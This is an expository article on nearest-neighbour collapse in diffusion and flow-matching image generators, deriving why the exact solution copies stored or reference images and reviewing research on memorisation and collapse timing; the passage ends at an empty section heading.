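# Nearest-neighbour collapse in diffusion and flow models: when conditioning copies stored images

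## Flow and diffusion models, and conditioning on examples

Diffusion models and flow models are machine-learning systems that generate images, sound, video and other data by gradually turning random noise into a finished example. Developers train a model on a large collection of examples, and users then request new ones, usually with a written description. Diffusion models date from 2015 and came into wide use after 2020. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced the training method behind many newer systems, and two other groups published closely related methods the same year. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists uses in image, video, speech and protein generation and in robotics.

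For any finite set of examples, the training problem for a diffusion or flow model has an exact solution that can be written down, and that solution generates only copies of the examples. The copying results from nearest-neighbour collapse. The exact solution moves each sample toward a weighted average of the stored examples, and in high dimensions almost all of the weight soon falls on the nearest one. Working image generators mostly produce new images, so they must depart from the exact solution. It is harder to determine how far they depart from it, and whether they still do when a user asks for something very specific.

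### From noise to image

A digital image is a long list of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, 196,608 in all, and can be treated as a single point in a space with that many dimensions. Call this point x_1. Now draw a second point, x_0, whose coordinates are independent Gaussian random numbers; on a screen it looks like static. Flow matching mixes the two:

x_t = t x_1 + (1 - t) x_0

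Flow time t runs from 0, where the mixture x_t is pure noise, to 1, where it is the finished image. In between, x_t moves in a straight line at the constant velocity x_1 - x_0.

*Diffusion and Flow Matching* (Bertrand and Massias, 2026) explains the training routine for newcomers. Each repetition picks a training image, some noise and a random time t, then mixes the image and noise to form x_t. The network receives x_t and t, but not the separate image and noise, and predicts the velocity. The routine then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error between this prediction and x_1 - x_0.

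No network can get this exactly right, because many different pairs of image and noise pass through the same point x_t. Under squared error the best possible guess is an average over all those pairs, each counted by its probability. Rearranging the mixing formula gives x_1 - x_0 = (x_1 - x_t) / (1 - t), so the best guess at a noisy image x is

u(x, t) = (m(x, t) - x) / (1 - t)

Here u is the velocity field, which gives the direction and speed of travel at each point and time, and m(x, t) is the average of the finished images that could have produced x. Curvo, Zhdanov and colleagues (2026) write in *Follow the Mean* that the velocity field "points toward this mean", at a rate inversely proportional to the time remaining. One can therefore convert a network's predicted velocity into a predicted finished image, and vice versa.

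To generate an image, the computer starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the velocity field in small steps until t = 1. With 20 equal steps, the step that begins at t = 0.5 covers a tenth of the distance to the currently predicted image, and the last step covers all of it. At the start, the prediction is the mean of the whole training set, since pure noise holds no information about any particular image, and it sharpens as the noise decreases. The final image depends on which images enter the average late in the process, and with what weights.

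Diffusion models learn to undo noise that a fixed process has gradually added to an image, and they usually add some fresh randomness at each step of generation. *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and Gaussian flow matching describe the same generative model with different noise schedules and weightings of the training error, so a result about the exact solution of one carries over to the other.

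Many large generators run this process on compressed images rather than pixels. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a shorter list of numbers called a latent, and a decoder turns latents back into images. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the standard set-up, in which the latent replaces the image in the mixing formula. The equations stay the same, but distance is now measured in latent space, the space of these lists, so the nearest image may not be the one a viewer would call most similar.

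### Labels, captions and reference images

Without conditioning, a generator returns some image that resembles its training set. Conditioning means giving the network extra information about what to produce. Mathematically, this changes only the best prediction, which becomes the average of the finished images compatible with both the noisy image and the extra information.

The simplest condition is a class label, chosen from a fixed list of categories. CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs used in many experiments on copying, has ten classes, such as dog and ship. Conditioning on the dog class reduces the number of candidate images from 50,000 to 5,000.

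A caption is free text and can be far more selective, since a long one may belong to only one training image. Systems that take captions or labels often strengthen their effect with classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the sampler takes (1 + w) times the prediction with the caption minus w times the prediction without it, where w sets the strength. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, call guidance a "controlled departure" from exact conditional sampling. In simple models that researchers can analyse fully, guidance makes outputs more typical of the requested class and less varied.

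Words are a poor way to specify a particular face, pet or art style, so users supply reference images. Smola (2026), in *Support-Conditioned Flow Matching Is Kernel Smoothing*, notes that reference-based adapters typically take between one and four. IP-Adapter, a widely used add-on for the image generator Stable Diffusion, feeds them in through cross-attention. The network compares the partly generated image with features of the reference, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average. Curvo and colleagues, without an add-on network, compute the weighted average of a bank of images, usually 20, directly from a formula and push the velocity of an existing model towards it. They tested this on FLUX.2-klein, a text-to-image generator with four billion parameters, without changing the model. When they combined the prompt "an elephant in a jungle" with a bank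 of pink elephants, the elephant came out pink.

References differ from labels and captions in where a copied image can come from. Labels and captions select among training images, so a copy of one of those images must come from the network's parameters. Memorisation is a trained model's capacity to reproduce particular training images in this way, and regurgitation is the appearance of a memorised image in an output. A user supplies reference images at generation time, so the network can copy one of them without having memorised anything.

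### What it means for a generator to generalise

Training images are a sample from a much larger population. The 5,000 dog images in CIFAR-10, for example, are a sample of all possible dog photographs, and a generator is trained to produce new members of that population. It generalises when its outputs fit the distribution the examples came from without copying the examples. Bertrand and Massias split generalisation into fidelity, diversity and novelty, and warn that no single number measures all of it.

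Novelty is the easiest part to measure. Under a common rule, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2023, a generated image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

The training error measures how well the network recovers training images from noisy versions of themselves. For a finite training set, the exact solution achieves the lowest possible error, and it produces only training images. An optimiser that drives the error down towards this minimum therefore drives the network towards copying, so low training error is not evidence of generalisation. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the training objective is "at odds with the stated goal" of the models.

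Image quality scores do not show whether a model is copying its training images either. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained the same kind of diffusion model on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. None of 10,000 generated images counted as a copy when the model trained on all 50,000 images for the standard length of time, but more than 90% did when it trained on 1,000 images with ten times as many passes through the data. They report that when a model copies much of its training set, the usual quality measures are close to optimal, including the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. This makes sense because copies of real photographs look real.

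A better test uses images that the network never saw. If we add noise to such an image, late in the flow, the exact solution will point towards the nearest training image, which is the wrong answer. A model that has learned the underlying distribution will do better. Buchanan and colleagues drew their data from a known mixture of Gaussian distributions, so they could generate as many new samples as they needed and measure the error on those. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so researchers must rely on a limited number of held-out pictures.

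Kadkhodaie and colleagues devised another check in 2024, which Bertrand and Massias describe. They split a data set into two parts with no image in common, trained a model on each, and had both models generate an image from the same noise. When the training sets are large enough, the two images are nearly the same, so neither model can be copying its own training set, because the other was not trained on it. Bertrand and Massias put the number of images required at about 10,000, which is tiny by the standards of classical statistics for data with so many dimensions.

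All of these statements are about averages. A generator can produce new images nearly always and still return a few training images, as researchers showed by extracting pictures from Stable Diffusion. Those few copies still matter to the photographers whose pictures are returned.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "nearest-neighbor collapse" comes from a May 2026 paper by Smola. Smola studied a model that receives a small set of samples from an unknown distribution and must generate more from the same distribution, and named three ways in which the exact solution for that small set can fail. In nearest-neighbour collapse, which occurs in high dimensions, one sample receives all the weight, so the solution no longer averages over samples. Geometry mismatch arises because the exact solution smooths equally in every direction, while real data may vary in only a few. Support scarcity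 means the set is too small to reveal the distribution it came from.

Smola was mainly concerned with the quality of the resulting estimates. The generation experiments used artificial distributions and compressed image features rather than images, and a separate measurement compared attention weights inside IP-Adapter with the theoretical weights. Neither tested whether an image generator reproduces a reference image. Curvo and colleagues observed the same effect in a full-size generator, where the weights collapse onto the nearest reference as t approaches 1, and they switch their guidance off from t = 0.85.

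The effect was known earlier under other names. In machine learning it was usually called memorisation, which here referred to the optimal denoiser, the function that best predicts a clean image from a noisy one. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the optimal solution can only replicate training data, and credited earlier work with the observation. The newer name is useful because it distinguishes a property of a formula, whose weights can collapse without any training, from a property of a trained network.

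Physicists reached the same conclusion from the theory of glasses. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) assumed a model that follows the exact solution and divided its path into three stages. The sample starts as noise, then settles into a broad class of images, and finally settles on one training image. They called this last transition "collapse" and likened it to condensation. A hot physical system spreads over a huge number of states, but below a critical temperature it can condense into a few with the lowest energy. The weights obey the same law, with squared distance to a stored example as the energy and the noise level as the temperature. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this correspondence to calculate when collapse begins, and *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the study of collapse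 to data made of discrete symbols.

### The argument for copying, in five steps

None of these papers alone shows that commercial generators will reproduce images when users give them captions or references. Reaching that conclusion from the formula takes five steps.

1. The exact solution for a finite set of stored examples predicts, at every moment of the flow, a weighted average of those examples.
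2. In high dimensions the nearest stored example takes nearly all of the weight. How early this happens depends on the number of examples and on how much they vary.
3. The output is then a copy. This is a claim about the finished image, whereas the step before it concerns only the weights along the way.
4. Trained networks behave like the exact solution. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) attributes any creativity in diffusion models to "the failure to perfectly optimize the training objective", so this step turns on how large that failure is and whether it is the same for every image.
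5. Conditioning shrinks the set that the model averages over. A label may leave thousands of images, a caption may leave one, and a user may supply a single reference.

If all five hold, conditioned generators reproduce their training images and copy the references they are given, most reliably when the request is most specific.

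## The exact solution for a finite set of images is a weighted average

The first step in that argument is a theorem whose proof needs little more than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an observation back to its possible causes. Let s_1, ..., s_N be the stored examples. The algebra is the same whether they are a training set of 50,000 photographs or two reference pictures. Training picks one at random, each with probability 1/N, and mixes it with noise. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) point out that the training problem has an explicit solution because the examples are drawn from a finite set rather than from the whole population of images.

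### Weighing the stored examples

Take a noisy image x at flow time t. If it came from s_i, then x = t s_i + (1 - t) x_0 for some Gaussian noise x_0. The noisy images that s_i can produce therefore form a cloud centred on the shrunken example t s_i, with standard deviation 1 - t in every coordinate. The density of this cloud at x is proportional to

exp(-||x - t s_i||^2 / (2(1 - t)^2))

where ||x - t s_i|| is the straight-line distance between the two points. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the 1/N chance of picking s_i in the first place, then divides by the total over all the stored examples. The factor 1/N is the same for every example and cancels, which leaves the kernel weights

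w_i(x, t) = exp(-||x - t s_i||^2 / (2(1 - t)^2)) / sum over j of exp(-||x - t s_j||^2 / (2(1 - t)^2))

Each weight is the probability that x came from s_i. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) describes the weight as the likelihood that x belongs to that example's flow path. If the set contains the same image twice, its total weight is the sum of the two copies' weights.

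The expected finished image is the average of the stored examples, each counted by its weight:

m(x, t) = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + ... + w_N s_N

The velocity then follows from the same formula as before:

u(x, t) = (m(x, t) - x) / (1 - t)

This u is the exact empirical field, the solution with the lowest possible training error. Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, split the training error at each flow time into the average squared distance between the network's field and the exact empirical field, plus a constant that no network can reduce. Lowering the training error at a given flow time therefore brings the network's field closer, on average, to the exact empirical field.

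Researchers can check how close a trained network is to the exact solution by comparing its predicted finished image with the exact weighted average. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) computes this prediction from the network's velocity u as m = x + (1 - t) u.

At t = 0 every weight is 1/N. As t increases, the divisor 2(1 - t)^2 shrinks, from 0.5 at t = 0.5 to 0.02 at t = 0.9, so the same difference in squared distance counts 25 times as much in the exponent. The weights are never negative and always sum to one, so the predicted image is always a blend of stored images, and the exact empirical field has no other source of image content. Gao and Li (2024), in *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?*, note that the path never leaves the space spanned by the stored examples and the initial noise. Any part of the noise outside the span of the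 stored examples fades in proportion to 1 - t.

Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, trace the formula to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa on empirical Bayes statistics. Their version gives the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which is what diffusion models usually learn. Bertrand and Massias convert the velocity u to the score with the equation score = (t u - x) / (1 - t). Scarvelis and colleagues considered using the formula to generate images without training a network. Each step would require a sum over the whole training set, and the output would be a training image, so they smoothed the formula to produce new images. Gao and Li proved the velocity version for a general family of Gaussian paths, and Bertrand and colleagues published the short proof by Bayes' rule.

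### Kernel regression and density estimation

Dividing the noisy image by t makes the formula easier to interpret. Write z = x/t for the rescaled point, and let

h = (1 - t)/t

The weights become

w_i = exp(-||z - s_i||^2 / (2h^2)) / sum over j of exp(-||z - s_j||^2 / (2h^2))

The stored examples now stay fixed, and time enters only through h. The value of h falls from infinity at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.5 and zero at t = 1. Other noise schedules change only how h depends on time. If the mixture is a times the image plus b times the noise, then h = b/a.

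Smola identified this average as Nadaraya-Watson regression, a method that Nadaraya and Watson each published in 1964. Regression predicts one quantity from another. To estimate the price of a 90-square-metre flat, for example, the method averages the prices of all the flats on record, giving more weight to those close to 90 square metres. The function that turns distance into weight is the kernel, here a Gaussian bell curve, and its width is the bandwidth. A wide bandwidth averages over many flats, while a very narrow one returns the price of the most similar flat. In a flow model, the noisy image corresponds to the floor area and the clean image to the price. The bandwidth is h, which decreases from a very large value to zero over the course of the flow.

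A kernel density estimate is a smooth estimate of a distribution, made by placing a Gaussian bump on every point in a finite sample and averaging the bumps. The noisy images, rescaled as x_t / t, follow exactly this distribution with bandwidth h, because each is a randomly picked stored example plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation h. When h is large, the bumps merge into one. They separate as h shrinks, and each narrows to a spike on one stored example as h approaches zero.

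Statisticians normally look for an intermediate bandwidth, because wide bumps blur the distribution and very narrow ones reproduce the sample. Under the exact empirical field, the bandwidth shrinks past this useful range to zero. Smola observes that developers in effect choose how the bandwidth narrows over time when they set the noise schedule.

The rescaling also gives a simple rule for how a sample moves. Differentiating z = x/t gives

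dz/dt = (m - z) / (t(1 - t))

so the rescaled point always heads straight for the current weighted average, which is also the direction in which the density estimate rises most steeply. Each time h falls by 1%, z covers about 1% of its remaining distance to m.

### Two examples on a line

Suppose there are only two stored examples, the numbers -1 and +1, and the rescaled point is z = 0.2. Its squared distance is 0.64 from +1 and 1.44 from -1. Dividing the difference, 0.8, by 2h^2 gives

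weight on +1 = 1 / (1 + exp(-0.4/h^2))

| Bandwidth h | Flow time t | Weight on +1 | Weighted average m | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The effective number of examples is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals N when all N examples have equal weight, and 1 when a single example has all the weight. In nearest-neighbour collapse, it is close to 1.

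The point z is the same in every row, so only the bandwidth causes the change. -1 is only one and a half times as far from z as +1, but at h = 0.1 its weight is about 4 × 10^-18 because the exponential greatly magnifies the difference in distance.

On an actual path, z moves as well. At h = 2 the average, 0.05, lies to the left of z, so z drifts back towards the middle. Once h drops below about 1, the average lies to the right of z, and z moves outwards to +1. The average always has the same sign as z, so a path never changes sides, and the output is +1 or -1 depending on the sign of the initial noise.

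### One attention head can compute the average

IP-Adapter takes in reference images through cross-attention, which has nearly the same form as the exact solution. Each attention head scores a list of vectors, the keys, against another vector, the query. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head then uses the weights to average another list of vectors, the values.

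The kernel weights are also a softmax, with scores -||z - s_i||^2 / (2h^2), so Smola's theorem follows almost immediately. An attention head that uses these scores, with z as its query and the stored examples as both keys and values, outputs exactly the weighted average m. The fixed formula (m - x)/(1 - t) then converts m into the exact velocity. The theorem holds for any finite set of examples and any flow time after 0, and the head has no parameters to learn.

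Standard attention scores a key by its dot product with the query, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Expanding the square shows how this differs from a score based on distance:

-||z - s_i||^2 / (2h^2) = (z · s_i)/h^2 - ||s_i||^2 / (2h^2) - ||z||^2 / (2h^2)

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term depends on the length of the key, and ordinary dot-product attention leaves it out. This makes no difference if all the keys have the same length, but otherwise it gives longer keys more weight than the distance score does. With stored examples at 1 and 3, a query at 1 and h = 1, the distance score puts a weight of 0.88 on the example at 1, and the dot product puts 0.12 on it. Smola recovers the missing term by adding two coordinates to every query and key. The formula that Curvo and colleagues apply to their reference images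 already includes the term.

The theorem shows what an attention head can compute, but not whether training produces such a head. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) describes some simple denoising tasks where training comes close. The best one-layer network for these tasks compares the noisy input directly with the examples in its context, by dot product, and returns a rescaled softmax average of them. The paper relates this to one retrieval step in an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged versions. The theorem does not cover IP-Adapter's attention, which uses learned comparisons and dot products, so we can only find out how closely its weights match the kernel weights by measuring them.

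### Every path ends on a stored example

At the end of the flow, the density estimate's bandwidth is zero and every bump has narrowed to a point, so the exact empirical field can generate only the stored examples, each with probability 1/N. This holds in any dimension, whether the data are two numbers on a line or images with 196,608 coordinates.

Gao and Li proved the result for individual paths as well. Once one example s has practically all the weight, m stays at s, and the distance from z to s shrinks in proportion to h until it reaches zero. The exceptions have no practical effect. In the two-number case, for example, a path that starts at exactly 0 stays there because the pulls from -1 and +1 cancel, but Gaussian noise has zero probability of being exactly 0.

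Some versions of flow matching, including the one Smola analysed, leave a little noise in the finished image. The bandwidth then stops shrinking at a small value, σ_min, and each output is a stored example plus Gaussian noise with that standard deviation. If pixel values run from -1 to 1 and σ_min is 0.01, the noise typically shifts a pixel by about one step on a 256-level brightness scale.

Using a finite number of steps also makes little difference. With 20 equal steps, the sampler returns the weighted average computed at t = 0.95. The bandwidth there is about 0.05, so the sampler could blend only stored examples that are almost identical.

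This output estimates the population of images as badly as possible under the total variation distance, a standard measure used by Ruthotto and Treister. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 1 between the copies and the true distribution because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite list of images.

Under the exact solution, each path leads to a single stored example whatever the dimension of the data, but dimension affects how early the path heads toward that example. Bertrand and colleagues measured the timing by mixing stored examples with noise and comparing the exact velocity at each mixture with the direction from the noise to the example they had used. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 coordinates, the two directions already agreed closely before t = 0.2. On points in a plane that form two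 crescents, again with 50,000 examples, the directions came to agree only in the middle or late part of the flow.

A bound by Gao and Li confirms that collapse does not require high dimension. Let M be the smallest distance between any two stored examples. At a given bandwidth, the probability that no example has more than a share τ of the weight is at most

(h/M) × N(N - 1) × log(τ(N - 1)/(1 - τ)) / sqrt(2π)

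This bound goes to zero as h does, in any dimension, and dimension can affect it only through M. It is far too loose to predict when collapse happens. For 50,000 examples and a share of 99%, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until h is less than a ten-billionth of M.

When only one example is stored, its weight is 1 from the start, so the weighted average has already collapsed onto it and the exact empirical field leads straight to it.

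## Why the nearest example takes all the weight in high dimensions

With two or more stored examples, the weights start out equal and shift to a single example during the flow. This happens late for data with few dimensions, but for image-sized data it can happen so early that almost the whole path leads to one stored image. The difference comes from how distances behave in high dimensions.

### The effective number of examples

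The effective number of examples, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, summarises a long list of weights in one number that is easy to track over time. It depends mostly on the examples with the largest weights. For example, if one example has 90% of the weight and a thousand others share the remaining 10%, the effective number is 1.2. The largest weight is always at least one divided by the effective number, so an effective number of 1.1 means that one example has at least 91% of the weight. Physicists call the sum of squared weights the participation ratio. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) uses its inverse to estimate how many training images still influence a diffusion model's next step. Smola recommends the effective number as a diagnostic because anyone with the stored examples can compute it at any step, without training a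 model.

Nearest-neighbour collapse occurs when this number is close to 1. It differs from mode collapse, in which a generator returns only a few kinds of output, because every stored example is still the end point of some paths. It also differs from model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety.

### Similar distances, unequal weights

Collapse onto the nearest example seems to conflict with a well-known result about high dimensions. In 1999 Beyer and colleagues showed that as dimension grows, the nearest and farthest points in a data set can end up at almost the same distance. According to Smola, the relative contrast between distances shrinks as 1/sqrt(d), where d is the number of dimensions. If all the stored examples are about equally far from the noisy image, one might expect them to have about equal weights.

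But the kernel does not work with ratios of distances. It takes the difference between two squared distances, divides it by 2h^2 and exponentiates the result, and the bandwidth h depends only on flow time. Compare two sets of four examples at h = 1:

| Squared distances | Excess of the farthest over the nearest | Weights | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 30% | 0.46, 0.28, 0.17, 0.10 | 3.1 |
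| 160, 164, 168, 172 | 7.5% | 0.86, 0.12, 0.02, 0.002 | 1.3 |

The distances in the bottom row are closer to equal, yet the nearest example has 86% of the weight. An increase of 4 in squared distance divides the weight by e^2, or about 7.4, while an increase of 1 divides it by only 1.6.

The bottom row shows what the top row would typically become if the data had 16 times as many dimensions. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the coordinates vary independently, the sum grows in proportion to d, but its variation from one example to the next grows only as sqrt(d). So the typical squared distance goes up by a factor of 16, and the gaps between examples' squared distances go up by a factor of 4. Relative to the distances, the gaps shrink to a quarter of what they were, in line with the 1999 result, but the kernel depends on their absolute size, which has grown.

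Differences in weight between stored examples become extreme at the size of real images. Assume that every coordinate of every stored example is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 1. At h = 1, halfway through the flow, the squared distance between a typical noisy image and an unrelated stored example then averages 3d, with a standard deviation of sqrt(10d). In 16 dimensions the average is 48 and the standard deviation is 13. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, they are 9,216 and 175. Although the standard deviation falls from 26% of the average to 2%, a gap of one standard deviation changes the weight by a factor of about 560 in 16 dimensions and about 10^38 in 3,072.

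### An experiment in two to sixteen dimensions

Smola looked for this effect in Gaussian mixtures, which are distributions made of several Gaussian clusters. A small transformer was trained to take a set of samples from a mixture and generate more from the same mixture. In some runs, Smola added one fixed attention head that computed the exact empirical field alongside the trainable heads, to see whether it helped.

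In two dimensions, the extra head improved the generated samples by 28%. When Smola repeated the test in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, the benefit fell steadily, reaching zero at 16. From 2 to 16 dimensions, the effective number of examples at t = 0.56 fell from about 9 to about 1. Each setting had at least four training runs. In a related test on features of ImageNet photographs, compressed to 64 coordinates, training broke down in three of the five runs with the extra head and in none of the three without it.

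According to Smola, a head whose weights have collapsed passes on a single stored example, which carries little information about the whole distribution. The measurements fit this explanation, but they show only that the effective number and the quality of the estimate changed together as the dimension rose. In Smola's further tests on spherical shells and rescaled image features, the two did not always change together. The fall in the effective number follows from arithmetic, and for simple data one can calculate when it happens.

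### When one example outweighs all the others

Under the exact empirical field, a rescaled point z on a path has the same distribution as a randomly chosen stored example, called the point's own example, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation h. The other stored examples lie farther away, but there are many of them. Collapse happens when the kernel term of the point's own example exceeds the sum of all the other terms.

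Let the N stored examples have independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. Write z = s_1 + h ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. In high dimensions the squared length of ε is close to d, so the squared distance from z to its own example is close to h^2 d. The kernel term of the own example is therefore about

exp(-h^2 d / (2h^2)) = exp(-d/2)

For any other example, average the kernel term over all the positions that the example could have. This is a standard Gaussian integral, and it equals

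(h^2 / (h^2 + σ^2))^(d/2) × exp(-||z||^2 / (2(h^2 + σ^2)))

Each coordinate of z is the sum of two independent Gaussian numbers, so ||z||^2 is close to d(h^2 + σ^2), and the exponential on the right is again about exp(-d/2). That factor cancels in the comparison. With N - 1 others, or roughly N, the result is

weight of the own example / total weight of the others ≈ (1 + σ^2/h^2)^(d/2) / N

The two sides balance when this ratio is 1, which happens at the bandwidth

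h = σ / sqrt(N^(2/d) - 1)

The ratio is inversely proportional to the number of stored examples. The dimension d appears as an exponent, so a large d makes the ratio very large even when σ^2/h^2 is small.

Biroli and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument. The noisy versions of one stored example lie in a ball with a radius of about h sqrt(d). The noisy versions of the whole population, including images outside the stored set, lie in a ball with a radius of about sqrt(d(h^2 + σ^2)). The large ball has (1 + σ^2/h^2)^(d/2) times the volume of a small one. At high noise, the N small balls overlap and together cover the large ball, so a noisy image could have come from many stored examples. As h falls, the small balls shrink, and at the threshold their combined volume equals that of the large ball. Below the threshold, the small balls are separate, each around one stored example.

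Setting σ = 1 and converting the bandwidth to flow time with t = 1/(1 + h) gives the collapse times below. They illustrate collapse for idealised data and are not measurements.

| Stored examples N | Dimensions d | Bandwidth h at collapse | Collapse time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 16 | 1.26 | 0.44 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 | 3,072 | 11.9 | 0.08 |
| 5 billion | 3,072 | 8.3 | 0.11 |

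With 50 examples, a number Smola used in several tests, collapse comes after t = 0.56 in two dimensions and before it in sixteen. This agrees with Smola's measurements at that time, which gave an effective number of examples of about 9 in two dimensions and about 1 in sixteen, although the comparison is between a mixture of clusters and a single Gaussian.

Collapse is also more abrupt in high dimensions. At the threshold, the odds in favour of a point's own example are even. According to the formula, halving the bandwidth from there raises the odds to about 4 to 1 for 50 examples in two dimensions, and to about 10^14 to 1 for 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions.

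Extra examples do little to delay collapse when d is large. The threshold is then close to σ sqrt(d / (2 log N)), with the natural logarithm, so it depends on the number of examples, N, only through the square root of log N. Having 100,000 times as many images moves the collapse time from 0.08 to 0.11. Delaying collapse until h = 0.5, two-thirds of the way through the flow, would take 5^(d/2) examples. That is 390,625 in 16 dimensions, about 2 × 10^22 in 64, and a number with more than a thousand digits in 3,072. Biroli and colleagues identify this exponential requirement as the curse of dimensionality in diffusion models.

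### The random-energy argument

Biroli and colleagues derived the same threshold in 2024 with a different clock. Their time, written here as τ, is 0 at the finished image and grows without limit towards pure noise. The noisy image is e^(-τ) times the stored example plus sqrt(1 - e^(-2τ)) times the noise. The bandwidth is the ratio of these two factors, which simplifies to

h = sqrt(e^(2τ) - 1)

Their collapse time for Gaussian data is

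τ_C = (1/2) log(1 + σ^2 / (N^(2/d) - 1))

Substituting τ_C into the expression for h gives h = σ / sqrt(N^(2/d) - 1), the threshold derived above. The data came from two well-separated clusters rather than one, but the formula is the same because examples in the other cluster are too far away to contribute by the time of collapse. Halving the number of relevant examples also makes no difference in the limit of high dimension.

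Their derivation also justifies a step that the short version takes for granted, which is replacing the sum over the other examples with its average. This can be misleading because the average kernel term may come mostly from examples so close to z that an actual set of N examples is unlikely to contain even one. Similarly, the average winnings in a lottery come mostly from a jackpot that a small group of players will almost certainly never win.

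The random energy model, which Derrida introduced in 1981 as a simple model of glass, involves this kind of sum. It has a huge number of states, each with a random energy. Low-energy states are individually more probable but rare. Condensation begins at the temperature where the states of middling energy are no longer numerous enough to offset their low individual probability.

For a diffusion model, the states are the other stored examples, and the energy of each is its squared distance from the noisy image z divided by 2h^2. The average of the sum comes mainly from examples at a squared distance of about h^2 d from z, which is as close as the example that was noised to produce z. The actual sum stays near its average while the set contains many such examples. Their expected number, about N / (1 + σ^2/h^2)^(d/2), falls as h falls and reaches one at the threshold. Below the threshold, the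 set typically contains no other example as close to z as the one that produced it, so that example takes nearly all the weight.

The average therefore stops being reliable at the moment when the noisy point's own example starts to dominate. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025) show that these two events coincide for a wider class of data. The result is exact only in the limit where N and d go to infinity with log N proportional to d. Biroli and colleagues describe their derivations as "at the level of rigor of theoretical physics". Collapse is gradual in finite dimensions, but their simulations with 20,000 examples from Gaussian mixtures matched the predicted times well.

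Achilli and colleagues also found that stored examples begin to attract nearby points before typical paths fall towards them. To find when this attraction begins, they compare the weights at a point placed exactly on a stored example, with no noise added. For 50,000 examples in 16 dimensions, with a spread of 1, that example outweighs the rest from about t = 0.53. A typical path is still too far from any example to be attracted, because the noise keeps it at a distance of about h sqrt(d). The region of attraction grows until it reaches that distance at t = 0.63, the collapse time in the table.

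How abruptly the weight collapses onto one example also depends on the position of the point. Ambrogioni analysed the weights at a point chosen without regard to the stored examples. At such a point, the weight first condenses onto a small group of examples, and a single one dominates only later in the flow. If h_c is the bandwidth at which condensation starts, the effective number of examples at a smaller bandwidth h is roughly 1 / (1 - h^2/h_c^2). This is about 2 when h has fallen to 70% of h_c, and 1.1 at 30%. A point on a path under the exact field has its own example nearby, so its weight shifts to a single example much more abruptly. The slower decline describes points off those paths, which a generator may reach if its steps are inexact.

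*Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* extends the calculation to two kinds of data generated together, such as sound and video. It reports that changing the strength of the link between the two barely changed the collapse time, and that the number of examples needed to avoid collapse still grew exponentially with the dimension. When information flowed only one way, as when a condition steers an image, the condition delayed collapse.

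### Tests on photographs

Photographs are not Gaussian, so Biroli and colleagues also derived a criterion for any data distribution. It compares the entropy of the noisy data with the entropy that N separate noise balls would have if none of them overlapped. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume that a distribution typically fills. Collapse happens when the two entropies are equal. This is the same geometric argument, but it doesn't assume that the population fills a ball. Researchers can estimate the entropy of the noisy data from the stored images alone, by adding noise to them many times and averaging the logarithm of the resulting density.

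To test the criterion, they trained networks on three sets of small photographs: pandas and seashores from ImageNet at 16 by 16 and at 32 by 32 pixels, and churches and conference rooms from LSUN at 64 by 64. They used only 2,000 ImageNet images and 200 LSUN images. With so few images, a network with 25.7 million parameters could come close to the exact solution, and its outputs were copies of the training images.

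Two tests located the time of collapse in these networks. In the first, the generator ran to a chosen time, and two copies of the half-finished image then continued, each with its own fresh noise. This test needs a diffusion sampler, because in a flow without added noise the two copies would follow the same route. Copies made early almost never ended at the same training image, while copies made late always did. The second test was to record which training image was nearest throughout a run and note the last time it changed.

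The two measurements agreed. At the average time of the last change, the cloned paths ended at the same training image about 60% of the time on all three data sets. The entropy criterion, which uses no network, gave times close to both. This is good evidence that the theory predicts when a copying network's output becomes tied to one training image. It is not evidence that networks with larger training sets collapse, because Biroli and colleagues chose training sets small enough for copying. When they trained on 40,000 LSUN images instead of 200, the network generated new images.

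### Effective dimension matters more than the number of pixels

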